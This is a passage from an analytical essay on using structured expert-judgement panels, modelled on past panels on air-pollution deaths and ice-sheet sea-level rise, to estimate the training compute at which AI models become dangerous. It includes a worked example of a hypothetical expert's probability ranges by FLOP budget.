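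Later studies have mostly supported the eleven. One found that deaths kept falling in a straight line as exposure fell below 15 micrograms, the American standard at the time. A follow-up with eleven more years of data at lower exposures again found no threshold. This is the best confirmation in any of the three cases, but a straight line just below 15 is little evidence against a threshold below 5, where K thought one was most likely to be. Panel members also led two of the later studies in EPA's summary, so some of the support is not independent.

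The five experts in an earlier pilot, in 2003 and 2004, were less sure that particles cause deaths and more inclined to include a threshold. Industrial Economics attributes the change mainly to new research, though the choice of experts may also have mattered. Either way, a panel's answer can go out of date within two years even if the air's effect on people stays the same.

### Ice sheets

The ice on Greenland and Antarctica would raise the sea by about 65 metres if it all melted. Computer models simulate its collapse poorly, so Bamber and Aspinall asked experts how fast each ice sheet would be raising the sea by 2100 in *An expert judgement assessment of future sea level rise* (2013). They invited 26 experts in 2010, of whom 14 answered, and 13 of those answered the same questions again in 2012.

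The researchers used Cooke's classical model to combine the experts' answers, but had only four seed questions, which they admit was fewer than ideal. The best possible calibration score with four questions is 0.84. An expert whose 90% ranges missed two of the four answers, with one range too high and one too low, would still score 0.25, so four questions can identify only the very worst experts.

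The 2012 panel's median estimate was that the ice sheets would add 29 cm to sea level by 2100, with a 5% chance of more than 84 cm. Since 2010, the upper limit for West Antarctica had risen from 10.5 to 16.9 mm a year, while the central estimate had hardly moved. The best estimates alone would not have shown that the panel had become much more worried about a collapse.

Bamber, Oppenheimer and colleagues (2019), in *Ice sheet contributions to future sea-level rise from structured expert judgment*, returned to the subject with 22 experts at two workshops, one in Washington and one near London, this time using 16 seed questions. As an example of the kind of question they used, they give one from the earlier study about how much mass Iceland's nine main ice caps gained or lost in 2009–10. That question is much closer to one about Greenland's future than a question about a released model's training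 compute is to one about the compute needed for a capability that no model has.

The organisers fixed the warming at either 2 °C or 5 °C by 2100, because they wanted the experts to judge how ice responds to warming rather than how much warming greenhouse gases will cause. The median estimate of the ice sheets' contribution to sea-level rise was 26 cm with 2 °C of warming and 51 cm with 5 °C, and the 95th percentiles were 81 cm and 178 cm. Six more years of research had made the experts less certain, which Bamber and colleagues call "negative learning". Researchers had discovered new ways the ice could collapse, but nobody yet knew how important they were.

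The estimates depended heavily on which experts were counted. After the organisers excluded two people who had misunderstood the definitions, eight of the remaining 20 passed a calibration cut-off of 0.01. The best-scoring cut-off would have left only two, but the organisers kept all eight so that both workshops would be represented. When Bamber and colleagues treat the different processes as independent, they get a median of 51 cm at 5 °C from the two top scorers and 81 cm from all 20 weighted equally. The 95th percentiles are 130 and 177 cm.

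Performance weights may also have moved the answer in the wrong direction in the first study. Bamber and Aspinall asked how likely it was that recent ice loss from Greenland and West Antarctica was part of a long-term trend rather than natural variation. The average answer was about 60% in both rounds with equal weights, but 34% in 2010 and 50% in 2012 with performance weights. By 2018, 18 of the 22 experts attributed Greenland's accelerating loss largely or entirely to outside causes such as warming, but they remained divided over West Antarctica. If the 18 are right, the equal-weight answer was closer for Greenland. One question with a disputed answer is weak evidence, but it gives no support for relying on four seed questions.

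After adding the effects of melting glaciers and the expansion of warming seawater, Bamber and colleagues found at least a 5% chance that the sea would rise more than 2 metres by 2100 with 5 °C of warming. They recommended that coastal planners allow for a rise that large, and some planning scenarios already did. The upper figure in the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change's 2013 report was less than 1 metre.

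Nobody can yet check these forecasts against the sea level of 2100. The panel's figures for Antarctica lie between those of models in which tall ice cliffs collapse under their own weight and those of models in which they don't. The accuracy of the panel's figures therefore depends heavily on how much such collapses add to sea level.

### Why training compute is harder

All three panels had advantages that a panel on danger-onset compute would lack.

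| | Tipping points and ice sheets | Fine particles | Danger-onset compute |
|---|---|---|---|
| Theory | Physics of ice, air and oceans, with incomplete models | Biology of heart and lung disease, also incomplete | Scaling laws, which predict a model's errors better than its abilities |
| Evidence near the threshold | Satellite records and traces of past warm periods | Deaths in cleaner and dirtier cities | Tests of existing models, none built to be dangerous with as little compute as possible |
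| Does the true level move? | Hardly | Slowly at most, as the mix of particles changes | Yes, it falls as training methods improve |
| Who can see the evidence? | Any researcher | Mostly any researcher | For the newest models, mainly the developers' staff |

The most important difference is that the compute threshold for dangerous AI moves over time. Climate scientists' estimates of tipping points fell from above 5 °C of warming to between 1 and 2 °C while the real tipping points stayed roughly where they were, so the newer estimates can correct the older ones. If one panel puts the compute threshold at 10^27 FLOP in 2026 and another puts it at 10^25 in 2029, both could be right, because the threshold itself could have fallen in between.

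A limit could itself cause some of that movement. A ban on training above 10^26 FLOP would give developers a strong reason to find ways to train more capable models within that limit, whereas no law can change the temperature at which Greenland's ice melts. A panel's estimate for a future year therefore depends partly on whether the government acts on it, so the organisers should tell the experts which policy to assume.

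People also affect which capabilities count as dangerous. If companies fix the weaknesses in their networks, a model that was good enough to help a criminal gang last year may not be this year. If criminals learn to use models better, a weaker model may be enough. The Amazon question had a similar problem with deforestation, and the researchers solved it by specifying how much deforestation to assume. Organisers could likewise tell a panel to assume the defences of December 2026, although the answer would then apply only to those defences.

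*Characterizing uncertain sea-level rise projections to support investment decisions* warns that the conditions for good expert judgement are hard to meet when nobody has observed the phenomenon and its causes are poorly understood. It adds that experts have been overconfident even about physical constants such as the speed of light. This criticism applies more strongly to compute. The precedents show that expert panels can produce answers governments find useful, but there is much evidence that the answer was right only for the particle panel.

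A panel on AI could learn how well it had judged related questions much sooner than a panel of glaciologists, who may have to wait decades. New models appear every few months, and a laboratory can train small ones in days.

### Asking about fixed levels of compute

The most useful practice to borrow is Kriegler and colleagues' way of asking. The organisers would keep the laboratory and the test from the complete question given earlier, but replace the request for quantiles with this:

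> For each budget from 10^24 to 10^29 FLOP, what is the probability that it would be enough for at least five of the ten models to pass? Give the lowest and the highest probability you could defend. Answer once for the training methods of December 2026 and once for those of December 2028.

An imaginary expert, Gita, might answer as follows.

| Budget (FLOP) | 2026 methods | 2028 methods |
|---|---|---|
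| 10^24 | 0–1% | 1–5% |
| 10^25 | 1–5% | 5–18% |
| 10^26 | 5–18% | 15–40% |
| 10^27 | 15–40% | 30–60% |
| 10^28 | 30–60% | 40–75% |
| 10^29 | 40–75% | 45–80% |

Each figure is the probability that danger-onset compute is at or below that budget, so the figures should never fall as the budget grows. Gita doesn't have to believe that a threshold exists. With 2026 methods, she leaves a 25% to 60% probability that danger needs more than 10^29 FLOP or that no amount of compute would be enough.

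A government that will accept a 5% risk would set its limit at 10^25 FLOP if it used Gita's highest probabilities and at 10^26 if it used her lowest. Kriegler and colleagues concentrated on the lowest probabilities because they worried that asking about a disaster makes it seem more likely. The lowest probabilities are right for arguing that a risk is too large to ignore, but a government choosing a cautious limit needs the highest.

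Gita's 2028 answers are mostly her 2026 answers moved up one row, so she expects better methods to cut the compute needed about tenfold in two years, or 3.2-fold a year.

Asking experts directly for a probability also avoids guessing the shape of a curve. *Towards the incorporation of tipping elements in global climate risk management* starts from an assumed distribution for each threshold and calculates the chance of passing it at different temperature targets. For Greenland, replacing a lognormal curve with a flat one between 1 and 4 °C changed the chances. Gita states her own probability at 10^26, so it doesn't depend on anyone's choice of curve.

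The list of budgets is an anchor, and experts may feel pushed to raise their estimates at each step, as some did in the malware workshop. The organisers should first try the question on a larger group, with half starting from the smallest budget and half from the largest, and ask some of that group for quantiles instead. If the formats give very different answers, the panel should see both sets and discuss why before settling on its own figures.

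Kriegler and colleagues' treatment of weights is also worth copying. In the earlier example of nine experts, three thought there was a 50% chance that danger begins below 10^26 FLOP and six thought there was a 0.4% chance, so equal weights gave 17%. If each expert's weight can rise or fall by up to half, the pooled chance ranges from 9% to 25%. If each weight can vary from zero to double, the pooled chance ranges from 0.4% to 33%. The first range is more useful here because it always gives both groups some weight.

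Organisers could borrow the ice-sheet panel's questions about extremes that might occur together. For example, its experts estimated how likely meltwater from Greenland was to exceed their 95th percentile for it if the flow of ice into the sea had exceeded their 95th percentile for that. Including such links raised the estimates of sea-level rise by roughly 15%. *Foundational Aspects for Incorporating Dependencies in Copula-Based Bayesian Networks* (Kurowicka, Aspinall and Cooke, 2024) reanalysed the answers and also found that the links made very high figures more likely.

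The two-stage design for compute leaves out such links, but a training method that needs surprisingly little compute might also produce dangerous abilities that the tests miss. If each surprise has a 5% chance and the two are independent, the chance of both is 0.25%. If the second has a 40% chance once the first has happened, the chance of both is 2%, eight times as high. The organisers should therefore ask the experts about such combinations.

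Finally, the organisers should repeat the panel every year, with some of the same people. The threshold changes as training methods improve, so returning experts should answer for the previous year's methods as well as the new year's. If Gita raises her figure for 10^26 FLOP with 2026 methods from 18% to 30%, she has learned something about the models of 2026. Any further increase for 2027 methods is her estimate of the effect of a year's progress.
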